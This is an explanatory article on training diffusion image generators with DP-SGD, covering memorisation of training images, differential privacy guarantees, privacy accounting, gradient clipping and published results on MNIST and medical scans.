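# Differentially private diffusion models: training image generators with DP-SGD, and the limits of quality and scale

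## Why would anyone train an image generator with differential privacy?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. People combine the two when they have images they cannot publish, such as medical scans, and want to publish artificial ones instead. They usually train the model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps each image's influence on every update of the network and adds random noise to the update.

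Hospitals are the standard case. Software that reads scans needs large and varied collections, but privacy concerns keep hospitals from pooling theirs. Removing patients' names is not enough, because the images themselves can identify people. The review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* mentions facial features in brain MRI scans and distinctive anatomical markers in X-rays. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, describe a scheme that is appealing for this reason. A hospital trains a generator on its private scans and publishes either synthetic scans or the generator itself, on the reasoning that a synthetic scan belongs to no patient. Several research groups have already released datasets or models on that basis.

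The reasoning holds only if the synthetic scans are new. Dar and colleagues tested this by training latent diffusion models, which work on compressed representations of images instead of pixels, on knee MRI, brain MRI, coronary CT and X-ray data. They generated as many scans from each model as there were in its training set and searched them for copies of training scans. On average across seven models, the models copied 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the scans they generated were copies.

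Those figures depend on what counts as a copy. The detector flagged a synthetic scan if it resembled a training scan more closely than 95% of training scans resemble their nearest neighbour in a held-out set. About one training scan in twenty would therefore pass the test by coincidence, and when a person labelled a sample of pairs by eye, the labels showed that the detector had wrongly flagged between 5% and 15% of the scans that were not copies. Some of the 3D copies also kept the overall anatomy but lost the fine detail. These effects are far too small to explain rates of 37% and 69%. Three of the four training sets were small (242 to 1,000 scans), which makes copying more likely, but the model trained on 10,000 X-rays still memorised 32.6% of them.

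### How a diffusion model works

Training needs only images and random numbers. Take an image x, written as a list of pixel values. Draw a noise level σ at random, then draw a noise image n in which every pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and add the two. The network D_θ receives the noisy image x + n together with the value of σ, and outputs a guess at the clean image. In the notation of Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, the loss that training tries to make small is

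L(θ) = E[ λ(σ) · ‖D_θ(x + n, σ) − x‖² ]

θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The double bars with the square mean "sum the squared differences over all pixels", λ(σ) sets how much each noise level counts, and E is the average over the random draws of x, σ and n. If a pixel's true value is 0.8, the noise moves it to 1.3 and the network predicts 0.9, then that pixel adds 0.01 to the sum before weighting. This σ is unrelated to σ_DP, the noise that DP-SGD adds for privacy.

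*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images, used a slightly different form. Its network predicts the noise instead of the clean image, and a timestep t from 1 to 1,000 replaces σ. Since the noisy image is known, a guess at the noise is also a guess at the image, so predicting the noise changes how errors are weighted more than it changes the task.

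Generating an image, or sampling, runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at the highest level. The network's first guess at a clean image is usually a blur, because almost any image could lie under that much noise, so each step goes only part of the way towards the guess. In the simplest version, a step from level σ down to a lower level σ′ replaces the current image x by

D_θ(x, σ) + (σ′/σ) · (x − D_θ(x, σ))

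which keeps the guess and shrinks the remaining noise in proportion. The network then makes a new and slightly sharper guess from the result, and the loop continues until the noise level reaches zero. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, which gives later steps a chance to correct earlier errors. To get an image of a chosen kind, one feeds the network a class label or a caption along with the noisy image, in training and in sampling alike.

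Diffusion models can copy training images because of the loss they are trained to minimise. On a finite training set, the function that minimises this loss exactly outputs a weighted average of the training images, with nearly all the weight on the one closest to the noisy input when the noise is low. Sampling with that function would return only training images. Real networks produce new images because they don't reach the exact minimum, and how close they get depends on their size, the length of training and the amount of data.

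### Extracting training images

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurement of the problem in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model with 890 million weights and 160 million training images. They picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different random starting noise ordinarily gives different pictures, so they treated at least 10 nearly identical images out of 500 as a sign of memorisation. Only then did they compare the result with the training image.

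Of the flagged images, 94 lay within a strict pixel distance of a training image, and visual inspection found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. Of these, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Most of the copied images had been used in training at least 100 times, although the search favoured duplicated images from the start.

The same procedure recovered 23 of the 1,000 images tried on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights. Those 1,000 were the most duplicated images of all, so this rate can't be compared directly with 107 in 350,000. A test on unusual images gives a fairer comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 training images least like their neighbours, each of which occurred only once in the training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Some models can therefore reproduce an image they were trained on only a single copy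 of, which matters more for patients than the reproduction of a much-repeated logo.

The team ran controlled experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the data, generated about a million images, and found 1,280 different training images among them, 2.5% of the set. They also tested membership inference, a weaker attack that only tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set. It identified 71% of the members while mislabelling 1% of the non-members as members. The comparable figure for image classifiers is below 20%. Over one training run, the share of members detected at the same 1% error rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as image quality improved.

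An outsider may not be able to carry out such extraction procedures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists what they rely on, including known captions, a searchable training set and several models trained on different subsets. Carlini and colleagues concede much of this and present their procedure mainly as a way to measure leakage. They add that captions in medical archives may follow a common format that an attacker could guess. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model also has to allow for future attacks.

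Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, leaked fewer training images in the same tests. A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator, a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's feedback, whereas a diffusion model is trained directly to reconstruct the training images. From a million samples per model, Carlini and colleagues recovered 301 CIFAR-10 training images from the best diffusion model and 150 from the best GAN, although the two had the same image quality by the usual score. They recovered 49 from the GAN with the lowest image quality.

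I would not conclude from this that diffusion is uniquely leaky.

On all three datasets in Dar and colleagues' 3D experiments, a transformer that worked on autoencoder codes memorised a larger share of the training scans than either diffusion model did. On X-rays, a GAN of reasonable quality produced no copies of its training images.

Simple remedies helped only a little. The CIFAR-10 models regenerated training images despite early stopping and other standard guards against overfitting. When Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the training set and retrained, the number of regenerated images fell from 1,280 to 986. Nobody can say in advance how much such a measure will protect a particular patient.

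### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy gives a bound that is guaranteed in advance, whatever the attacker tries. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, describes it as a measure of the added risk to a person from taking part in a database. An attacker can still learn facts about the population, including facts that bear on someone who never took part. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed differential privacy successfully.

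The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, d and d′, which are identical except that one contains a single extra record. In this setting a record is normally one image. Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training run, whose output is a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

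The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices. The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the extra image. Smaller ε and δ mean more privacy, and the two values together are called the privacy budget.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker's test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members has at most a 2.718 × 1% + 0.001% chance of correctly identifying a member, or about 2.7%. At the same false-positive rate, the attack on the unprotected CIFAR-10 models identified 71% of members. The factor e^ε, which is 2.718 here, grows quickly, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to about 22,000 at ε = 10. Setting ε to 10 is common in this field, but its usefulness is disputed.

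The same inequality limits extraction. A generator trained without a certain photograph has practically no chance of producing it almost pixel for pixel. Adding the photograph to the training set can raise that chance to at most 2.7 times its original value plus one in 100,000, which is still very small.

The δ term allows a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails outright, and δ must be smaller for larger datasets. An algorithm that published one randomly chosen record out of N would satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/N, so Dockhorn and colleagues give 1/N as a rule-of-thumb upper limit for δ.

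The guarantee covers one record, so it weakens for a patient with several scans or a picture with several copies. For k records, ε becomes kε, and δ grows as well. At ε = 1, three scans from one patient let output probabilities differ by a factor of e³, about 20, and a hundred copies of one photograph leave it with no meaningful protection. Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had many copies in the training data, so private training still needs deduplicated data.

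Two properties make the definition practical, and *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, by Dwork and Roth, gives the standard treatment of both. The first is composition. If one computation on the data satisfies (ε₁, δ₁) and another satisfies (ε₂, δ₂), publishing both results satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Ten queries with ε = 0.1 each therefore have a combined ε of at most 1. Training reads the private images at every update, often thousands of times, so simple addition would give a total too large to be useful. A privacy accountant is a calculation that finds a tighter bound.

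The other property is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, keeps the same guarantee. To prove this, let f be any procedure applied to the trained model, and let S be a set of possible results of f. The result is in S exactly when the model is in T, the set of models that f turns into members of S. The definition bounds the probability that the model is in T, so it bounds the probability that the result is in S with the same ε and δ.

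Sampling is such a procedure, because it uses only the weights and fresh random numbers, not the private images. The owner can therefore publish any number of generated images, or the weights themselves, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The guarantee also covers any classifier that someone later trains on the generated images. It doesn't cover results that use the private data again, for example if the owner compares the samples with real scans and publishes only the closest matches.

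In principle, DP-SGD was the obvious fix for the problem Carlini and colleagues had found, so they tried it. Training on CIFAR-10 diverged every time, even with budgets of ε = 50 and above, where the privacy guarantee is very weak. Either clipping the gradients to any meaningful degree or adding the noise without clipping was enough to make training fail. They left the cause to later work and noted that others had already trained small diffusion models with DP-SGD without much loss of quality. Their result shows that DP-SGD does not work as a drop-in change to an ordinary diffusion codebase, but not that it cannot work at all.

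### Two scores for generated images

Research on private generators mostly reports two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception, built to classify everyday photographs, turns every image into a list of features. One then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g), and takes

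FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average image differs, the rest when the variety differs. Lower is better.

Downstream accuracy measures how useful the generated images are. Researchers generate a labelled set, often of 60,000 images, train a classifier on it alone, and count how often the classifier labels real test images correctly.

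FID and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images can diverge, because FID as usually computed ignores labels. Shuffling the labels of a perfect set of generated digits leaves its FID unchanged, but a classifier trained on the shuffled set does no better than chance. A generated seven with odd texture or smudged edges can raise the FID and still help a classifier learn to recognize sevens.

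Dockhorn and colleagues took a single private model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.2. They sampled from it in two ways, changing only the sampler settings and not the weights. One setting gave an FID of 61.9 and an accuracy of 71.9%. The other gave a much worse FID of 104 but a higher accuracy of 86.3%.

Later work also shows that methods can rank differently by image quality than by classifier accuracy. In *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), a modified version of one private diffusion method had worse FID than the original on all four test datasets at ε = 1, but better accuracy on three. On one dataset, FID worsened from 16.6 to 23.4 while accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.3%. *DP-DocLDM* (2025), which studies scanned documents, reports that the variant with better-looking images produced significantly worse classifiers at ε = 10.

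Neither FID nor the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images shows whether a generator is copying its training data. Ho and colleagues followed standard practice and computed their CIFAR-10 FID of 3.17 against the training images; against the test images it was 5.24. A generator that only reproduced its training set would get a perfect FID of zero against that set, and a classifier trained on its output would do as well as one trained on the real data.

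## How does DP-SGD train a diffusion model, step by step?

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of images, with no limit on how much one unusual image can change the average.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the version of DP-SGD that researchers still use. DP-SGD limits each image's effect on each update, where a limit is easy to enforce. Training normally and adding noise to the finished weights would be simpler, but there is generally no useful bound on how much those weights depend on one image, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

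### One update

In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model with 4.2 million weights on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, with no public pretraining. They made 4,000 updates with a batch size of B = 4,096, a noise multiplier of σ_DP = 2.852 and a clipping norm of C = 0.001, and reported ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

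Each update starts with Poisson sampling, in which every image enters the batch independently with probability q = B/N, where B is the expected batch size and N is the number of training images. Here q is 4,096/60,000, or about 6.8%. The batch holds 4,096 images on average, but the actual number usually differs by a few dozen.

The training code adds diffusion noise to each image in the batch as usual, then computes the loss and its gradient for each image separately. Standard software returns only the average gradient of a batch. Storing a gradient for each image takes more memory, so implementations often process a large batch in small groups.

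Next comes clipping. The length ‖g‖ of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds C, the code shrinks the gradient to length C and keeps its direction:

clip_C(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Shorter gradients pass through unchanged. The code sums the clipped gradients of the whole batch, adds a normal random number with standard deviation σ_DP·C to every entry of the sum, and divides by B:

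G = (1/B) · ( Σᵢ clip_C(gᵢ) + σ_DP · C · z )

Here gᵢ is the gradient for image i, and z is a list of independent normal random numbers with standard deviation 1. Dockhorn and colleagues' implementation divides by the expected batch size rather than the number of images actually sampled, because the sampled number would depend on whether a particular image is in the dataset.

An optimiser then uses G to update the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts η·G, where η is the learning rate. Both diffusion papers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Adam uses G but not the images themselves, so by the post-processing rule it adds no privacy loss.

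In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
repeat T times:
    batch = each image with probability q = B/N, independently
    total = 0
    for each image x in batch:
        draw a noise level σ and a noise image n
        loss  = λ(σ) · ‖D_θ(x + n, σ) − x‖²
        g     = gradient of loss with respect to θ
        total = total + g · min(1, C/‖g‖)
    G = (total + σ_DP · C · z) / B       # fresh z for every update
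    θ = optimiser_step(θ, G)
```

For each image, DP-SGD can also average the loss over several noised copies before clipping the gradient. This technique, called noise multiplicity, does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Why clipping comes first

Suppose a network has only two weights and a batch has two images, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5. With C = 1, the first gradient shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and the second stays as it is, so the sum is (0.9, 0.4). If σ_DP = 1 and the random draw is (−0.7, 1.2), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.6), and the optimiser receives half of that, (0.1, 0.8).

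The noise is much larger than the signal here because the batch has only two images. The sum of the gradients grows with the batch as long as they point in roughly the same direction, but the noise doesn't. In the MNIST run, the noise in each entry of G has a standard deviation of 2.852 · C/4,096, or about 0.0007 · C, although all 4.2 million entries receive noise.

Removing the first image from the example changes the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. No image can change the sum by more than C. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore σ_DP times the largest possible change, and the privacy proof depends on that ratio.

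The privacy proof fails if the code adds the noise before clipping. An image with a gradient of length 1,000 would dominate the noisy sum, and clipping that sum to length 1 would not change its direction. The sum would still point almost exactly along that image's gradient, so an attacker could learn the gradient's direction.

DP-SGD must also clip each image's gradient before averaging the batch. Abadi and colleagues point out that non-private training often uses clipping too, for stability, and that clipping the average is usually enough for that purpose. It is a poor way to protect privacy, because one image could reverse the direction of the clipped average, a change of up to 2C, however large the batch. Clipping each gradient first limits one image's effect on the average to C/B. With B = 4,096, clipping the average would require about 8,000 times as much noise for the same protection.

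The noise a diffusion model adds to its training images doesn't protect them enough, because the loss compares the network's prediction with the clean image x, so the gradient depends directly on x. At low noise levels, even the noisy image is easy to recognise. The noise also averages out over repeated use. The MNIST run draws each digit about 273 times and makes 128 noised copies each time, and the average of those 35,000 copies would show the digit clearly. Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from diffusion models that were all trained with the same noising.

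The published privacy analysis of DPGEN, an earlier private image generator, contains this mistake. DPGEN trains its network on noised versions of private images, but the analysis leaves out the resulting privacy loss. Dockhorn and colleagues list this as one of three errors in the analysis.

### Adding up the privacy cost

The privacy accountant starts with a single update and an attacker who knows every image in the batch except one and wants to learn whether that one is there. In the worst case, that image's clipped gradient has length C. After dividing by C, the attacker has to distinguish between two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation, σ_DP.

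The clipping norm C scales the noise but does not enter the privacy accounting, as *Lap2* (2026), a study of DP-SGD with another kind of noise, also explains. For a given δ, the total ε depends only on the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ_DP and the number of updates T, so changing C from 1 to 0.001 does not change the privacy guarantee.

Adding normal noise in proportion to the largest possible change is known as the Gaussian mechanism. The ratio of the two distributions' densities at a point z is exp((2z − 1)/(2σ_DP²)), which grows without limit as z increases. No finite ε can cover every outcome, so δ has to absorb the rare draws far out in the tail. By a standard result, one release satisfies (ε, δ) for ε below 1 if

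σ_DP ≥ √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

A single release at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore needs σ_DP of about 9.7. The MNIST run used less than a third of that noise and made 4,000 releases. It can still stay within a usable privacy budget because it samples the data at random and uses a better method to add up the privacy loss across releases.

Sampling strengthens privacy because a given digit takes part in only 6.8% of the updates and the attacker doesn't know which ones, an effect called amplification by subsampling. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) shows that the privacy loss from an update falls roughly with the square of the sampling rate q, so halving q cuts the loss to about a quarter.

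To add up the costs, they use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ]

The order α is a number greater than 1. Higher orders give more weight to the outcomes that would tell an attacker most. For the Gaussian mechanism without sampling, the divergence is α/(2σ_DP²). With Poisson sampling and a whole-number α, Mironov and colleagues give the exact cost of one update as

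r(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ binom(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k² − k)/(2σ_DP²))

The sum runs from k = 0 to α, and binom(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of α. Costs of the same order simply add, even though each update depends on the results of earlier ones, so T updates cost T · r(α). This is Rényi composition. The total converts to an ordinary guarantee by

ε = T · r(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

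The conversion is valid at every order, so an accountant tries many and keeps the smallest ε.

In the MNIST run, each update adds 0.00124 to the privacy loss at order α = 4. Without sampling, it would add 0.246, about 200 times as much. Over 4,000 updates, the privacy loss reaches 4.96. Converting this to ε adds ln(100,000)/3, or 3.84, for a total of ε ≈ 8.8. Neighbouring orders give larger values of ε, 9.4 at α = 3 and 9.1 at α = 5.

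The reported ε is 10, so the run appears to have used less than its full privacy budget. Dockhorn and colleagues also trained on MNIST with B = 4,096 and reported ε = 10, but they used less noise (σ_DP = 2.488) and slightly more updates, about 4,400. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' run should therefore have a lower ε than theirs. The difference matters little in practice, since e^8.8 is still about 6,600.

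Mironov and colleagues' accountant is the most likely source of the figure of 10. The MNIST run follows a recipe for training classifiers from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the paper reporting the run. De and colleagues used that accountant as implemented in the TensorFlow Privacy library. Dockhorn and colleagues used Rényi accounting in another library, Opacus, and mention that tighter methods exist.

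Rényi accounting grew out of the original DP-SGD paper's moments accountant, which tracks the same quantities in different notation. Abadi and colleagues compared the moments accountant with strong composition, the best general rule at the time. For 10,000 updates with q = 0.01, σ_DP = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, strong composition gave ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26. Both are valid upper bounds for the same training run, but the second is tighter.

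The calculation bounds what an attacker could learn from all the noisy gradients together, not just from the final model. De and colleagues note that the owner could therefore publish every intermediate version of the network under the same privacy budget.

It also assumes that the code draws its batches by Poisson sampling. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) derives the amplification formula for a general mechanism, and the proof relies on each image entering the batch independently. Dockhorn and colleagues sample this way. Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis, but for speed they shuffled the images and split the list into batches.

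### Bias from clipping, variance from noise

DP-SGD introduces two kinds of error into the gradient. Clipping adds bias, so the average clipped gradient can point in a different direction from the true one, however many images there are. The privacy noise adds variance, a random error that differs at every update and partly cancels out over time.

Lowering the clipping norm C reduces the noise but can distort the summed gradient more. Before clipping, the example gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4) sum to (3.3, 3.6), which points 47° above the horizontal axis. The noise in each entry is proportional to C, so the length of the clipped sum divided by C measures the signal relative to the noise.

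| C | Clipped sum | Direction | Length of the sum ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (3.3, 3.6) | 47° | 0.10 |
| 5 | (3.3, 3.6) | 47° | 0.98 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 24° | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0) | 0° | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | (0.0012, 0) | 0° | 1.2 |

At C = 50, clipping adds no bias, but the noise is ten times as large as it needs to be. At C = 1, the longer gradient loses most of its influence, and the combined gradient's direction is wrong by more than 20°. Once C is smaller than both gradients' norms, both gradients are clipped to the same length and count equally. Lowering C further shrinks the signal and noise by the same factor, so the direction error and the noise-to-signal ratio stay the same.

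*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) bounds how large the true gradient can still be after T updates with its variant of DP-SGD. The bound has separate terms for unfinished optimisation, random noise and clipping bias. With the privacy budget fixed, the choice of clipping threshold C involves a trade-off between noise and bias, because the part that comes from privacy noise grows with C², while the clipping term contains a factor of 1/C². The bound is a worst case and doesn't give the best C for a real network.

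De and colleagues also cite a result that the biased, clipped average is in general not the gradient of any function. So we can't assume that DP-SGD is minimising a slightly altered loss, as we could if clipping only reweighted the images by fixed amounts.

Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. That works as a rule of thumb, but the median is computed from private images. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, say private training is highly sensitive to the threshold, which can be hard or even infeasible to tune. They analyse a method that resets C during training to a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths. This method has a bias similar to that of a fixed threshold, but a suitable schedule of quantiles and step sizes can reduce it.

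The two diffusion papers use values of the clipping norm C that differ by a factor of 1,000. Dockhorn and colleagues used C = 1. They found that a much larger C made results significantly worse, while a smaller one had little effect. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used C = 0.001 because they had observed that the gradients of diffusion models usually have small norms, especially when training starts from a pretrained model.

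These choices conflict less than they seem to. If C = 1 already clips most gradients, a smaller C mainly rescales G, as in the last two rows of the table. Adam largely cancels this rescaling because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. De and colleagues remove it entirely by dividing the clipped gradients by C, which lets them tune the learning rate separately. Gradient lengths also depend on conventions in the code, so a value of C means little outside the codebase it comes from. If the loss averages the squared errors over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit instead of summing them, every gradient becomes 784 times shorter, and C must be 784 times smaller to have the same effect.

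### Why diffusion models suffer more than classifiers

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise in the same way when training classifiers, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give two reasons why this disrupts the training of diffusion models more.

The diffusion loss is noisy even before DP-SGD adds privacy noise. A classifier given the same image twice with the same weights computes the same loss, unless its training randomly changes the image or the network. Diffusion training draws a new noise level and a new noise image each time, so the same image can produce very different gradients. Removing light noise from a digit, for example, is a different task from reconstructing the digit under heavy noise. Ordinary training averages this randomness out over a very large number of updates. In DP-SGD, it adds to the variance from the privacy noise, and the privacy budget limits the number of updates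 available for averaging.

The other reason is that diffusion models need more training than classifiers, even without privacy. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues trained their non-private diffusion model for 800,000 updates with 128 images each. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare this with a standard classifier, a Wide ResNet, which needed fewer than 80,000 updates. Each diffusion update also takes more computation, because the network outputs a whole image instead of one label, so researchers can do fewer trial runs to find good settings.

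For a fixed privacy budget (ε, δ) and sampling rate, the required noise multiplier grows with the square root of the number of updates, according to Abadi and colleagues' main theorem. Extending the MNIST run from 4,000 updates to 800,000 would multiply σ_DP by about 14, to roughly 40.

Ho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run made about 200 times as many updates as the private MNIST run, but it drew only about six times as many images (about 102 million against 16 million), because private runs use far larger batches. Still, the private run has to learn from only 4,000 updates, each affected by clipping bias, privacy noise and the randomness of the diffusion loss.

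## What had to change for training from scratch to work?

In 2022 Dockhorn and colleagues trained the first diffusion models with DP-SGD and called them DPDMs. They changed the diffusion model and its training settings but kept the DP-SGD algorithm the same. Diffusion models are usually very large networks trained with small batches for hundreds of thousands of updates, which makes sense when an update uses only computing time. A private update also uses some of the privacy budget, so on MNIST a DPDM trains for only 300 passes over the data, or about 4,400 updates.

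The noise in those updates, σ_DP, rises as the privacy budget ε shrinks. It was 2.5 at ε = 10, 18.3 at ε = 1 and 82.5 at ε = 0.2. Some of the changes matter mainly when the noise is high.

### Several noised copies of each image

Ordinary diffusion training draws one noise level and one noise image for each training image in a batch, so the loss depends heavily on chance. With noise multiplicity, DPDM training draws K noise levels and K noise images for each training image instead, and averages the losses:

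L̃ᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ λ(σᵢₖ) · ‖D_θ(xᵢ + nᵢₖ, σᵢₖ) − xᵢ‖²

The code then computes one gradient from L̃ᵢ and clips it to length C.

A larger K doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Image i still adds a single vector of length at most C to the sum, and removing the image removes all K copies at once. The accountant computes the privacy loss only from the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of updates, and K changes none of these. Making K times as many updates with one copy each would also average out the draws, but each extra update would add to the privacy loss.

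The averaging reduces only one source of randomness. Ignoring clipping, the variance of one entry of the noisy gradient G is roughly

Var(G) ≈ (1/B) · (V_images + V_draws/K) + (σ_DP · C/B)²

V_images comes from which images happen to be in the batch. V_draws is how much a single image's gradient varies between draws, and the last term is the privacy noise. Using K independent draws divides V_draws by K and doesn't change the other terms. Dockhorn and colleagues proved the 1/K rule for the loss. To check whether gradients behave similarly, they took one MNIST digit and a trained model, redrew the noise 1,000 times for each K, and found that the gradient's variance fell sharply as K grew.

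Averaging more draws also makes more of the clipped gradient point in the useful direction, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose the random error from one draw is five times as long as the image's average gradient and at right angles to it, and that C is smaller than both. With K = 1, the clipped gradient has length C, but its component along the average gradient is only 0.20 · C. With K = 32, the error shrinks to 0.88 times the length of the average gradient, and the useful component grows to 0.75 · C. The privacy noise is unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio is almost four times as large.

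On MNIST at ε = 1, FID fell from 76.9 at K = 1 to 44.8 at K = 8 and 34.8 at K = 32, and downstream accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.4%. Most of the FID improvement came by K = 16, where FID was 36.9. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, benefited less. Its FID fell from 72.5 at K = 1 to 61.4 at K = 2, but only to 57.7 at K = 32. Its accuracy was 78.8% at K = 16 and 77.1% at K = 32, so differences of a point or two in these tables may be due to chance.

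The network runs K times per image, which takes more computation, and in Opacus, the library Dockhorn and colleagues used, peak memory grows with K². Training on MNIST took about a day on eight V100 graphics processors. Without privacy, the extra computation would be better used for more updates.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found no plateau at 32. They averaged over random crops and horizontal flips as well as noise draws, and on CIFAR-10 the FID was still falling at 256 copies, though they settled on 128 to save computation. Their CIFAR-10 model started from public pretraining, so the result doesn't contradict the MNIST one. Dockhorn and colleagues point out that crops and flips, unlike extra noise draws, change the loss whose variance the averaging reduces. The changed loss also rewards generating cropped and flipped pictures, unless the network receives the crop or flip as an extra input.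 This is harmless for trucks, which still look realistic when mirrored, but not for digits such as 7, and for MNIST Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used noise draws only.

### Which noise levels to train on

At high noise levels, a diffusion model learns coarse structure because the noise hides finer detail. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, noise with σ = 2 makes a single pixel almost uninformative. Averaging over a block of 7 × 7 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to 2/7, or about 0.29, so you can still see which blocks contain part of a pen stroke. The network can learn roughly where the ink goes, but not what its edges look like. At σ = 0.1, the digit is plainly visible and the task is to clean up the edges.

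Sampling starts at high noise levels, where the model sets the coarse layout of the image. If that layout doesn't form a digit, clean edges won't fix it. The coarse layout is easy to learn in ordinary training, but Dockhorn and colleagues suspect that under a strict privacy budget, clipping and privacy noise make even this hard to learn, and that training should therefore focus more on high noise levels.

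They tested this by comparing four published recipes: the older VP ("variance preserving") and VE ("variance exploding"), and the newer v-prediction and EDM. A recipe fixes how often each noise level comes up, how much weight λ(σ) its errors get, and how the code turns the network's raw output into a clean image. The first column of numbers below, calculated from the recipes' formulas, gives the share of training effort that falls on noise levels above σ = 1, counting each draw by its loss weight relative to EDM's. The other columns give results measured on MNIST.

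| Recipe | Effort above σ = 1 | FID, ε = 0.2 | Accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-prediction | 33% | 97.8 | 84.4% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| EDM | 16% | 119 | 49.2% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| VP | 15% | 197 | 24.2% | 72.6% | 97.0% |
| VE | 3% | 171 | 13.9% | 26.0% | 63.8% |

The fairest comparison is between v-prediction and EDM, which handle the network's output in almost the same way and differ mainly in their noise levels. At ε = 0.2, accuracy is 35 points higher with v-prediction, but at ε = 1 and above the two are almost equal. The 35-point gap also comes from only one dataset. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, v-prediction reached 71.8% against 66.6% for EDM, and EDM had the better FID. The preference for high noise levels therefore has good support only for very strict privacy budgets.

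VP does far worse than EDM with nearly the same share of effort at high noise, so noise levels can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is how each method uses the network's output. In VP and VE, the network predicts the noise, and the code subtracts σ times that prediction from the noisy image. At σ = 80, where sampling starts, an error of 0.01 in the prediction becomes an error of 0.8 in the image. With v-prediction and EDM, the network's output at high noise is close to the image, so its errors aren't magnified. Magnifying errors does the most damage when private training makes the network inaccurate, which would explain why VP catches up at ε = 10, where the privacy limit is looser.

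Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also changed how often they sampled each noise level, in an MNIST run at ε = 10. Uniform sampling puts 60% of the draws between timesteps 200 and 800, and they raised this to 90%. Accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%, or 40 more of the 10,000 test digits. Like Dockhorn and colleagues, they shifted training away from the lightest noise. They call timesteps 200 to 800 moderate, but on the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used, these run from about σ = 0.7 to σ = 25. A similar shift helps when fine-tuning a pretrained model, for partly different reasons.

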